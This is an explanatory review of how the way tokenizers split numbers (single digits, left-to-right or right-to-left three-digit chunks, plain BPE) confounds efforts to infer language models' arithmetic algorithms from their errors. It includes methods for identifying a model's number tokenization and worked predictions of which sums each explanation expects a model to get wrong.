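# Tokenization as a confound when inferring algorithms from arithmetic errors

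## What arithmetic errors can show, and how number tokenization interferes

Researchers use large language models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems as evidence of how the models calculate, much as teachers do when a pupil misses every sum that needs a carry. A language model's errors are harder to interpret because the model processes numbers as tokens, units of text that can each hold one digit or several. The way a number divides into tokens affects which problems the model gets wrong and at which digit the mistake appears. Tokenization is therefore a confound, a second factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same errors.

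### Tokens, forward passes and carries

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. Most current tokenizers use byte pair encoding (BPE), a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. BPE alone splits numbers irregularly, so many developers have added a rule for digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes two such rules. Single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token. The other rule groups digits in threes, starting from either end of the number. A left-to-right (L2R) split turns 12345 into 123 and 45, while a right-to-left (R2L) split turns it into 12 and 345. A chunk is a token that holds two or three digits of a longer number.

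The model writes its answer from left to right, one token at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the network, and then becomes part of the input for the next pass. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the consequence with 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and has to produce all of 578 in one forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens receives eight and writes 5, 7 and 8 in three successive passes, with the digits it has already written available as context. A random guess among the valid tokens is right one time in 1,000 with three-digit tokens and one time in ten on each pass with single-digit tokens. The odds of guessing the whole answer are therefore the same, but the model with three-digit tokens has to do more of the work in a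 single pass.

Column addition, the method taught in schools, runs in the opposite direction. In the standard description, given in *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), it lines up the operands (the numbers to be added), adds each column starting from the units, and carries a one to the next column whenever a column's sum exceeds 9. In 347 + 231 no column produces a carry, so the leading 5 follows from 3 + 2 alone. In 347 + 253 = 600 the leading digit depends on the last column. The units sum to 10, the carry from them brings the tens to 10, and the carry from the tens changes the leading digit from 5 to 6. A model that answers without first writing out intermediate steps has to work out these carries before it writes its first digit.

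### From a pattern of errors to an algorithm

To infer an algorithm from arithmetic errors, a researcher starts with a candidate, such as a faulty version of column addition, and predicts which problems the model should get wrong and what the wrong answers should look like. The researcher then tests the model and, if its errors match the predictions, concludes that it runs that algorithm.

Psychologists drew the same inference from children's subtraction. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) held that attributing a "bug" to a pupil meant predicting both which problems the pupil would miss and the digits of the wrong answers. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes an addition bug in which a pupil forgets to clear the carry after using it and so adds it again in later columns. A pupil with this bug will answer 328 + 917 with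 1345 instead of 1245.

Studies of language models make this inference in stronger and weaker forms. Singh and Strouse took a very regular error pattern in GPT-3.5 as a sign of some underlying algorithm rather than loose matching against sums in the training data. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and sorted the errors by two mistakes a person could make in column addition: shifting an operand sideways, and getting the carry wrong in a column whose digits sum to 9 or 10. These mistakes account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and more than half of the errors of every model tested. Bie and colleagues described the models' strategies as error-prone and dependent on design, and traced part of the shifting to tokenization. They did not conclude that the models carry out column addition.

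Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offered a bolder reading in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They proposed that small errors in attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens, build up as a problem gets longer, and they derived a two-parameter curve for accuracy against length. For addition, the curve fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic, and Raju and Netrapalli suggested that this model may choose different algorithms for different lengths. To test this, they prompted the model to turn each number into a list of digits and follow fixed steps, and its accuracy then followed the curve.

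That result supports their reading, but the prompt both imposed an algorithm and replaced the original numbers with separated digits. The second change probably matters little here, since Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 already uses single-digit tokens. On a model that splits numbers into three-digit chunks, the same check could not distinguish a change of algorithm from a change of tokenization.

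### One general procedure or many partial rules

Researchers care about the answer because it helps predict how a model will handle untested problems. A general procedure for addition works for any pair of numbers, within the limits of its reliability, but a collection of partial rules may work only where enough of them apply. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), finding a general and reliable addition circuit inside a model gives grounds for trusting it to answer unseen examples correctly, as long as it keeps using that circuit.

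The evidence from inside models is mixed. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the arithmetic of several models to what it called a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result, and each slightly raises the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and nearby numbers, and other neurons that respond to different patterns narrow the choice.

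*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to a general procedure in the related model Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons contribute to the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a shared mechanism can consist of many small parts.

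Feucht and colleagues also found that the model often gives the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". They transferred the model's internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly into an ordinary addition problem, and the model produced the correct sum (30, in this example) in 63% of trials. In those trials, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might well have blamed the addition.

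*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) scores several candidate explanations by how well each predicts a model's behaviour, but notes that this does not single out one algorithm. Exact computation and rules of thumb may coexist in the same model. A good fit therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that alternative explanations fit worse, and for long numbers researchers can easily overlook tokenization as one of those alternatives.

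Nikankin and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues did not face this problem, because their addition problems used numbers small enough to fit in one token. Tests of generality usually use longer numbers, where the problem does arise. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that such tests measure both the ability to represent a longer numeral and the ability to apply the addition procedure to it. Failure on a ten-digit sum could therefore come from either one.

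### What the split does to 3789 + 8791

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* uses 3789 + 8791 = 12580 to show how splitting numbers into tokens can disturb a sum. A bar marks each boundary between tokens.

| Split | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | 378\|9 | 879\|1 | 125\|80 |
| R2L | 3\|789 | 8\|791 | 12\|580 |
| Single-digit | 3\|7\|8\|9 | 8\|7\|9\|1 | 1\|2\|5\|8\|0 |

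With the R2L split, the chunks behave like large columns. Adding 789 and 791 gives 1580, so the last answer token is 580 and 1 carries over. The first answer token is then 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. The model still has to work out the carry before it writes 12, but every answer token corresponds to one pair of operand tokens.

The L2R split breaks this correspondence. The first tokens, 378 and 879, sum to 1257, and the carry from 9 + 1 raises that to 1258. But the first answer token is 125, so the model has to hold the 8 back for the next token, 80, where it precedes the 0 from 9 + 1. The token 80 therefore combines digits from the sums of both pairs of operand tokens. This mismatch is called token misalignment, which means that digits of the same place value sit in different positions within the operand and answer tokens. Here, the tens digit is the last digit of a three-digit token in the operands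 but the first digit of a two-digit token in the answer.

Changing one digit of the second operand gives 3789 + 1791 = 5580. The L2R split is now 378|9 + 179|1 = 558|0, and the chunks line up again: 9 + 1 = 10 leaves 0 and carries 1, and 378 + 179 + 1 = 558. The tokenizer and the operand lengths are unchanged, so the misalignment in the first problem came from a length mismatch, in which the answer has more digits than either operand.

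This makes it hard to infer algorithms from errors, because when the operands are equally long, the answer gains a digit exactly when the leftmost column produces a carry. Suppose a model solves problems like 3789 + 1791 and fails on problems like 3789 + 8791. It may be running column addition and mishandling the final carry. The pattern fits equally well a model that handles carries well but fails when the chunks of the answer no longer match those of the operands. Collecting more problems of the same two kinds would not distinguish these explanations, since the carry and the misalignment always occur together.

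### Two ways in which tokenization can mislead

The split may keep a model from applying a workable way of adding that its weights already support. There is some evidence of this in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose accuracy on addition rises without further training when the same numbers arrive in R2L chunks. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the original errors that such a model lacks a procedure for carrying. But the errors do show that its procedure, unlike a fully general method of addition, depends on a favourable alignment of tokens.

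Alternatively, training on a particular split may have taught the model a different computation. A network gets one correction during training for each token it predicts. As Baeumel and colleagues point out, a model that writes 578 as one token therefore gets a single correction for the whole number, with no indication of which digit was wrong, whereas one that writes each digit as a separate token gets three. They trained small networks on three-digit addition, with the units digit written first, and examined the internal state at the equals sign, just before the answer. In networks that wrote one digit per token, a simple classifier could recover the first answer digit from that state but did little better than chance on the other two. In networks that wrote the whole answer as one token, a classifier could recover all three digits by the last layer.

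Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a related effect on how networks represent numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained models from scratch on addition. When numbers were split into several three-digit tokens, each answer token was a sum modulo 1000 (the remainder after division by 1000), and the models learned to represent numbers by their remainders, as if arranged around circles. When each number was a single token, several strategies could solve the task, and the outcome varied with the optimizer, the method that adjusts the network's weights.

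A network can evidently learn to work digit by digit even when its tokens can contain several digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons that handle particular digit positions in three models with multi-digit tokens. They found similar digit-specific processing in Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens.

When training on a particular way of splitting numbers into tokens has shaped a model's computation, the resulting errors reflect an algorithm the model actually runs. A correct description of the model has to include that algorithm, even if the tokenizer may be why the model learned it, so it is wrong to call the errors "only tokenization". Changing the split at test time can help distinguish this case from one where the split only obstructs the computation. If the new split restores the right answers, the old one was an obstruction.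 If it does not, the question stays open, because the model may have learned a computation tied to the old split, or the new tokens may simply be unfamiliar to it.

Published work often doesn't give readers enough information to judge either possibility. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mention how the tested models tokenize numbers. A careful researcher therefore starts by finding out how the model splits numbers, then derives the errors that each explanation predicts and sorts the observed errors by length, digit position and carry. The next experiments change the split, first in the prompt, then in the tokens of an open model, and then in training, where the researcher can vary the question's split and the answer's split separately. Comparisons across models and checks of internal activity come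 last.

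## Finding out how a model splits numbers

Language models split numbers in four main ways: plain BPE, single digits, left-to-right chunks of three digits, and right-to-left chunks of three digits. A model's family doesn't reliably indicate which one it uses, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek have all changed their scheme between versions.

### How the four schemes arise

Plain BPE tends to give single tokens to numbers that were frequent in the text used to build its vocabulary. Buckley (2024) reports in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* that GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore have single tokens for small numbers, the years from 1930 to 2020 and common longer values such as 10000. Other numbers split irregularly, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249 as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1. Wang and Lu (2023) point out in *Learning Multi-Step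 Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* that even three-digit numbers can split inconsistently, since the tokenizer of RoBERTa, an older language model, keeps 520 whole but splits 521 as 5|21.

This irregularity can make errors look random. A pupil would find 2249 + 30, 2250 + 30 and 2251 + 30 about equally hard, since none of them needs a carry. But GPT-2's tokenizer puts the tens digit in the middle of a three-digit token in 2249, at the start of a two-digit token in 2250 and at the end of a three-digit token in 2251. If a model handles one of these arrangements badly, it will get some problems wrong and others right even when they have the same length and number of carries. A researcher who sorts errors only by length and carry might conclude that the model is guessing, or that it has memorised only some sums. Sorting the errors by how the numbers are split could reveal a pattern.

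Under plain BPE, a number with its own token is usually a common one, so a model may do better on that number simply because it appeared more often in training.

The other three schemes depend on pre-tokenization, which cuts the text into pieces before BPE starts. BPE then merges characters only within a piece. Developers usually write the rule for cutting as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. An unofficial version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, *tiktoken 3.5.1*, includes the patterns of several model families. The GPT-3 pattern matches a run of digits of any length as one piece, so BPE can split it anywhere. The pattern for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 has `\p{N}`, which matches exactly one digit and so produces single-digit tokenization.

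The GPT-4 pattern includes `\p{N}{1,3}`, which matches one to three digits, as many as possible. The tokenizer scans from the left, so it splits 42069 into 420 and then 69. This greedy rule alone produces L2R chunks. The vocabulary contains every string of one, two or three digits (10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tokens), so each chunk becomes a single token. Singh and Strouse suggest that OpenAI may have chosen chunks for compression, since the same number of training tokens then holds more numerical data.

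To get R2L chunks, the pattern has to look ahead. Hugging Face added a step before Llama 3's own pattern with the expression `\d{1,3}(?=(\d{3})*\b)`. The outer brackets contain a lookahead, a condition on the text that follows. It accepts a group of one to three digits only if the number's remaining digits form complete groups of three. In 42069, the group 420 fails because two digits remain. The group 42 passes because 069 remains, and 069 passes because no digits remain, so the result is 42|069.

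A pattern of this kind fixes where chunks begin and end but doesn't guarantee one token per chunk. Hugging Face also used R2L chunking with GPT-2's plain BPE vocabulary, which lacks tokens for many three-digit strings, so those chunks could still split irregularly.

### Running the tokenizer

For an open model, the researcher loads the tokenizer that comes with the weights, encodes the prompt and decodes the tokens one at a time. The prompt should be complete, including any worked examples and chat-format markers, because neighbouring characters can change the split. Storing the splits for every problem in the test set next to the answers helps when sorting the errors later.

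Some closed models also have public tokenizers. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* shows how to run the company's tokenizer locally. `encoding_for_model` selects the right vocabulary for a model's name, and `encode` turns text into a list of token numbers. The length of that list gives only the token count, so the researcher has to decode each entry to see where the text was split.

### Counting tokens when the tokenizer is secret

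Anthropic's and Google's APIs can count the tokens in a text. A researcher can submit numbers of increasing length and see how the count grows.

| Digits in the number (d) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, single-digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tokens, chunks of three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A count of d tokens for a d-digit number suggests that the model splits numbers into single digits, and a count of d/3 rounded up suggests chunks of three. Bie and colleagues used this test in their error study and got d for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and exactly d/3 rounded up for Claude Opus 4.1.

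Testing one number of each length is not enough, because plain BPE can match either row on some numbers. The numbers 2249, 2250 and 2251 all have two tokens in GPT-2, just as they would in chunks of three. Plain BPE can be recognized because its splits vary among numbers of equal length. *tokenizer playground*, an online demonstration, describes a five-digit number that splits into two tokens while the next one splits into three. A good sample therefore includes many random numbers of each length, along with some recent years and round numbers, which plain BPE tends to keep whole.

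A token counter's raw count includes tokens that aren't part of the number. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* found that a message containing only the letter "a" returned a count of 8, of which 7 came from the message format. A one-token number returned 9, because a message that starts with a digit has one extra token. Subtracting only 7 therefore makes a number look one token longer than it is. The project at first rejected 1,006 genuine tokens for this reason, nearly all three-digit numbers.

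One way around this is to look only at how much the count rises from one length to the next, since a constant number of extra tokens cancels out. The other, which the project adopted, is to place the text between two section signs (§) and subtract the count for the two signs alone. The number of extra tokens can also differ between models, so a correction worked out for one model should not be applied to another. According to *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's token counts, the count is two tokens higher for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5.

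### Why the count does not reveal direction

The number 12345 has two tokens whether it is split as 123|45 (L2R) or 12|345 (R2L). The two directions give equal counts at every length, as long as each string of up to three digits has its own token. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator* describes a test that looks for boundaries by cutting a string in two and counting the tokens in each part separately. If the counts add up to the count for the whole string, the cut is taken to lie on a boundary. On 12345, the cuts after the second and third digits both pass, so the test can't distinguish the R2L split from the L2R split.

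As Bie and colleagues note, Claude Opus 4.1's token count matches those of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which split numbers into chunks from left to right. The count would also match if Claude split numbers from right to left, so it doesn't show which direction Claude uses. The direction affects which errors to expect, because only left-to-right chunks become misaligned when a final carry lengthens the answer. Inferring the direction from the model's errors would be circular, because the researcher needs the direction to interpret those errors.

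Direct evidence has to come from the tokens a model writes. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and limited the number of tokens in its reply. With one token the reply was empty, with two it was "1", and with three it was "1000". An L2R tokenizer would have produced "100" first, so Claude 3 writes numbers in R2L chunks. The empty reply shows that an extra token comes before the number, but Buckley could not identify its purpose.

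Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, used a related method. They asked Claude 3 to repeat a string and watched the reply arrive over the network piece by piece. To check that the pieces were tokens, they had it repeat a string of "asdf"s with the output limited to one token and then two, and got "as" and then "asdf". Either method works well with a number whose digits are all different. With 12345, the split is R2L if the first piece is 12, L2R if it is 123, and into single digits if it is 1. The model should answer without reasoning first, because reasoning tokens usually count towards the limit.

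Both tests date from 2024, and Anthropic has since changed its tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, identified Opus 4.7 as the first model with the change, as far as he could tell. *opus 4.7* (2026) compared that model with earlier ones and found 31% more tokens for English prose but no change for digits. Digits are therefore likely still grouped in threes, though the unchanged count can't show whether the grouping still starts from the right. The November 2026 version of *ctok* displays 12345 as 12|345 for all Claude models since Claude 3, but its documentation warns that Claude does not reveal token boundaries and that the display is only one of the splits consistent with the count. R2L remains the best guess for current Claude models, and repeating the copying test would be a sensible check for any argument that depends on it.

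### The characters around the number, and the answer

A number tested on its own may split differently in a real prompt. With older tokenizers, the most common reason is a preceding space. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 pattern attaches that space to the number, so 677 after a space and 677 at the start of a line are different pieces and may split differently. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows a tokenizer of this kind, in which 127 is one token, 677 and 804 are two each, and one of the tokens is a space followed by a 6. The GPT-4 pattern keeps spaces out of number tokens, so a preceding space doesn't change how the digits split.

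Signs rarely change how the digits are split either, but they can merge with each other. In 12+-5, the GPT-4 pattern groups the plus and the minus into one piece, which BPE may turn into a single token. If it does, the model receives the operation and the sign of the second number together, and a sign error could be mistaken for an arithmetic error.

Tokenizers start counting digits again after a decimal point, so an L2R tokenizer splits 12345.678 into 123|45|.|678. Counting from the left works better after the point because it always puts the tenths digit first. For example, 0.123 and 0.1234 become 0|.|123 and 0|.|123|4, and their digits line up. The Hugging Face pattern counts from the right on both sides of the point, so it splits 0.1234 into 0|.|1|234. This separates the tenths and hundredths digits, which share a token in 0.123. R2L chunking, which aligns whole numbers, can therefore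 misalign decimals. The pattern also requires the number to end at a word boundary, so it skips 12345km, and Llama 3's own rule then splits the digits as 123|45.

Commas have the largest effect. A left-to-right tokenizer splits 12345 as 123|45 but 12,345 as 12|,|345, so the comma produces the same digit groups as right-to-left tokenization. A test set that contains both formats therefore splits numbers in two different ways. With single-digit tokenization, each comma only adds a token. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* shows this for Qwen3.5, which splits 1,000,000 into seven digits and two commas.

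Researchers should check how the model splits numbers in its answer as well as in the question. Models may write commas without being asked, and graders often remove them. Bie and colleagues removed them before comparing answers. This is fair for scoring, but it makes 1,234 and 1234 look identical, although GPT-5 would write the first as 1|,|234 and the second as 123|4. Researchers should keep the raw output and, for an open model, the token IDs it generated.

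Re-tokenizing the finished text may not recover the tokens the model wrote. It yields the canonical tokenization, which is the split the tokenizer itself produces, and a model can write a different one. When Hugging Face gave Llama 3 8B a few examples in R2L chunks, the model wrote its answers in R2L chunks too, although its training had used L2R. Re-tokenizing those answers with the standard tokenizer would have given the wrong boundaries.

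### Which models use which scheme

The table separates historical entries from the most recent evidence for each family. The last column gives the basis for the recent entry, or for the historical entry if there is no recent one.

| Family | History | Most recent evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-2, GPT-3 (2019–2020): plain BPE; GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (2022–2024): L2R | GPT-5, gpt-oss (2025), GPT-5.4 (2026): L2R | OpenAI's published patterns |
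| Claude | Claude 2.1 (2023): plain BPE; Claude 3 (2024): R2L | Opus 4.1 (2025) to Opus 5.5 (2026): chunks of three, probably R2L | Counts, in Bie and colleagues and *ctok* |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024): L2R | Gemini 2.5 (2025): single-digit | Counts, in Bie and colleagues |
| Gemma | Early Gemma (2024): single-digit | Gemma 3 (2025): single-digit | Google's documentation |
| Llama | Llama 1 and 2 (2023): single-digit | Llama 3 to 3.3 (2024): L2R | Pattern, in *tiktoken 3.5.1* |
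| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 (2024): single-digit | V3, R1 (2024–2025): L2R | Pattern, in *tiktoken 3.5.1* |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 (2024–2025): single-digit | Qwen3.5 (2026): single-digit | Tokenizer file, in *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* |
| Mistral | First models (2023): single-digit | Unconfirmed | Token list, in Singh and Strouse |
| Others | Gopher, GPT-J, Chinchilla, OLMo (2021–2024): plain BPE; PaLM (2022): single-digit | None | Singh and Strouse |

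The entry for GPT-5.4 involves a small inference. *tiktoken-rs*, another library built on OpenAI's tokenizer, lists the model as supported, and all the general-purpose vocabularies OpenAI has published since GPT-3.5 split numbers into tokens of one to three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) confirms that Llama 3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also use tokens of one to three digits.

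The entries for Gemini and Mistral are less certain. Buckley listed Gemini 1.5 Pro under L2R chunks in July 2024, but the counts for Gemini 2.5 indicate single digits. Google may have changed the scheme, or the earlier entry may have been wrong. For Mistral's newer tokenizer, *tiktoken 3.5.1* reuses the GPT-4 pattern, which would mean that Mistral had moved from single digits to L2R chunks. The library is unofficial, so this is weak evidence, but Mistral's own tokenizer file would show which scheme it uses.

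## Working out which errors each explanation predicts

Once researchers know how a model's tokenizer splits numbers, they can work out which sums each explanation predicts the model will get wrong, and at which digit. They should do this before looking at any answers, because almost any wrong digit is easy to explain afterwards. The predictions follow from arithmetic and the tokenizer's rules, so they show where a model with a certain weakness should fail. Researchers still need to test whether a real model fails there.

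### The place value of a chunk

In an n-digit number, digit i from the left is in the 10^(n−i) place. For example, the 8 in 8302080 is digit 1 of seven, so it is in the millions place, 10^6. With an L2R split, chunk j ends with digit 3j, which is in the 10^(n−3j) place. The last chunk may be shorter and always ends at the units digit.

Because n appears in that formula, the same chunk has different values in numbers of different lengths. The token 830 stands for 830 × 10^4 at the start of 8302080 but 830 × 10^5 at the start of 83020801. A digit's position within its token also depends on the number's length. The thousands digit comes first in its token in a seven-digit number, second in an eight-digit number and third in a nine-digit number.

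With a right-to-left (R2L) split into three-digit chunks, the last digit of chunk k from the right has place value 10^(3(k−1)), regardless of the number's length n. The thousands digit, for example, is always the last digit of its token. The model still has to compute how many chunks follow the first one, but each place value keeps the same position within its token, counting from the right.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, encountered the length problem when they added a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, which uses L2R chunks. The module had to copy each number's digits into a row of ten fixed positions. When they aligned the numbers at the units digit, training often failed to converge or gave no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Aligning them at the leading digit worked, because the fourth digit from the left is always in the second token. This evidence comes from one unusual module,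 but it suggests that the dependence on length can be hard for a network to learn.

The formula also implies that two numbers split L2R line up, meaning their token boundaries fall at the same place values, if their lengths differ by a multiple of three. For example, 830|208|0 and 352|9 both have a boundary between the tens and the units. When two operands and their answer are equally long, all three line up, but an answer with one more digit lines up with neither operand. This only matters for answers of four digits or more, since shorter ones fit in a single token.

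### A worked example

Singh and Strouse illustrate the problem with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The L2R split is 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36. The operand chunks end at the 10^4, 10^1 and units places, while the answer chunks end at the 10^5, 10^2 and units places.

Adding the chunks in pairs gives 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. The second sum is too long for its three places, so its leading 1 carries and turns 1182 into 1183. The results are now 1183, 153 and 6, which give the correct digits when written in a row. But the answer's tokens divide that row differently:

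- The first token, 118, takes only three of the four digits in 1183.
- The second token, 315, starts with the 3 left over from 1183 and continues with the first two digits of 153.
- The third token, 36, combines the last digit of 153 with the 6.

The first token should be fairly easy. Both 1182 and 1183 begin with 118, so the model can write it correctly without accounting for the carry. A carry would change the first token only if the leftover digit were 9. The fourth digit of the answer is harder because the model has to add the carry from the second pair of chunks to the leftover 2 from the first pair, then put the result in front of digits from the second pair. Misalignment therefore predicts answers whose first three digits are correct and whose fourth is wrong, the pattern Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5. The seventh digit comes just after the next boundary and could fail for the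 same reason.

The R2L split is 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536. The pairs give 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Each answer token is the sum of one pair of operand tokens.

This example slightly favors R2L, because no chunk sum carries into the next chunk with the R2L split, but 208 + 945 does with the L2R split. A model that struggled only with carries between tokens would therefore also improve after switching to R2L. Changing one digit gives a fairer test. In 8302680 + 3529456 = 11832136, one carry passes between chunks with either split, from 268 + 945 in L2R and from 680 + 456 in R2L. If a model gets sums like this right only with the R2L split, carries between tokens are a less likely reason.

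### Four explanations and their predictions

**Faulty carrying.** The model adds column by column but sometimes gets a carry wrong. Bie and colleagues look for this in close carries, columns that sum to 9 or 10 including any incoming carry. When the model gets one wrong, the digit to the left should be too large by 1 if the column sums to 9, and too small by 1 if it sums to 10. They also propose that each close carry fails independently with probability p, so a sum with c close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^c. About a fifth of the columns in random sums are close carries, so a 50-digit sum has around ten. With p = 0.02, the model would get about 82% of such sums right. Accuracy should fall steadily as sums get longer, wherever the token boundaries are.

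A cruder version of this explanation is that every carry is hard, so accuracy falls as the number of carries rises. A test of this version should leave out sums whose answer is longer than the operands, because these sums always contain at least one carry and a tokenization effect could look like an effect of carrying.

**Looking only one place ahead.** *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes a model that uses only the next column to decide whether a carry will arrive. If the two digits in that column sum to 8 or less, it cannot produce a carry, because an incoming carry would raise the sum to 9 at most. If they sum to 10 or more, a carry is certain. If they sum to exactly 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so the model has to guess and is wrong half the time. In 147 + 293 the tens digits sum to 13, so the model correctly starts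 the answer with 4. In 147 + 255 they sum to 9, so it may start with 3 or 4.

The expected error rate depends on the test set, so researchers should calculate it from their own problems. Baeumel and colleagues predict that such a model gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but their calculation treats the 19 possible values of t as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common value, produced by 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs, so the model should be right only 95% of the time. Accuracy should also fall as more numbers are added, because larger carries become possible and more column sums become ambiguous.

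If the model writes three digits per token, the guess should affect the last digit of a token, since that digit depends on the column just beyond it. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with six-digit operands and six-digit answers. In 111|382 + 111|634 = 223|016, the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens column produces a carry, so the model may write 222 instead of 223. Six-digit numbers split the same way from either end, so misalignment can't explain any errors.

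The token misalignment explanation is that the model can add pairs of chunks but has trouble regrouping the results. If so, it should get sums wrong when the answer has an extra digit, with errors starting at the fourth digit. The size of the error may help identify the cause. If the model misses only the carry, the fourth digit will be off by 1. If it loses the leftover digit and guesses, the error can be any size, and only about a fifth of wrong random guesses would be off by 1.

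**Short leftover tokens.** With an L2R split, a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a token of one or two digits. That token might be hard to process, or it might make the place values of the earlier chunks harder to work out. Either way, accuracy should peak at lengths that are multiples of three, and Bie and colleagues found this cycle in GPT-5.

Misalignment alone should not produce such a cycle, because when both operands are random numbers of the same length, about 60% of their sums have an extra digit, and that share barely changes with length. A researcher can also check whether the short token in the question or the one in the answer causes the errors, since eight-digit operands end in a short token but a nine-digit sum does not.

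The table assumes a model that uses L2R chunks of three.

| Explanation | Sums at risk | First wrong digit | Size of error | After a change to R2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty carrying | Sums with close carries | Any digit just left of a close carry | 1 | Errors stay in the same columns |
| Looking one place ahead | Sums where the digits just after a token boundary in the answer add up to 9 | Last digit of a token (third, sixth and so on) | 1 | Errors move with the token boundaries |
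| Token misalignment | Sums with an extra digit in the answer | Usually the fourth | Any | Errors disappear |
| Short leftover tokens | Sums with lengths that are not multiples of three | No fixed position | Any | Errors may remain, because the short token moves to the front |

If the model looks one place ahead, we can predict especially precisely which digits are at risk when the split changes. In an eight-digit answer, they are the third and sixth with L2R chunks and the second and fifth with R2L chunks.

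A researcher can also choose sums on which the explanations disagree:

| Sum | L2R split | Explanations that predict difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 | 830\|208\|0 + 352\|945\|6 = 118\|315\|36 | Misalignment, short tokens |
| 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536 | 430\|208\|0 + 352\|945\|6 = 783\|153\|6 | Short tokens |
| 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | 111\|382 + 111\|634 = 223\|016 | Faulty carrying, looking one place ahead |
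| 111521 + 111534 = 223055 | 111\|521 + 111\|534 = 223\|055 | Faulty carrying |

Neither seven-digit sum contains a close carry. The last sum separates the two carry-based explanations. Its hundreds digits sum to exactly 10 with no incoming carry, so the column counts as a close carry, but looking one place ahead is enough to get it right. A real test needs many sums of each kind, because a model may fail on any single sum for unrelated reasons.

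Tokenization may also affect shifted-operand errors, which are wrong answers that match the sum with one operand shifted left or right. A model that splits numbers into three-digit chunks and aligns each chunk with the one next to its correct match would shift an operand by three places. It might then answer 8302080 + 3529456 as if the first number were 8302080000. A model with single-digit tokens that made the same mistake would shift the operand by one place.

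### Why choosing different sums is not enough

A final carry always comes with a length mismatch, as in 3789 + 8791, even when the operands differ in length. Both happen exactly when the sum reaches 10^d, where d is the length of the longer operand, so no set of problems can include one without the other.

With an L2R split, a final carry also misaligns any answer of four digits or more with the longest operand, because the answer is one digit longer and numbers line up only when their lengths differ by a multiple of three. Shorter sums such as 57 + 68 = 125 avoid this because every number is a single token. But the model writes such an answer in one forward pass, so its success on short sums is weak evidence about longer ones.

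Operands of different lengths can cause some misalignment even without a final carry. In 830|208|0 + 352|945 = 865|502|5, the second operand is out of line with the other two numbers. This is a milder problem than the one in the worked example, because the answer still lines up with the longer operand. Singh and Strouse count such sums as a length match, because the answer is as long as one of the operands. Six of their nine length-match combinations have an operand that is out of line. Researchers who expect misalignment to cause errors should decide in advance whether they expect errors in these sums too.

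Selecting sums by length can also restrict which digits they contain. If an eight-digit number plus a seven-digit number has a nine-digit answer, the longer operand must begin with 9 and the answer with 10.

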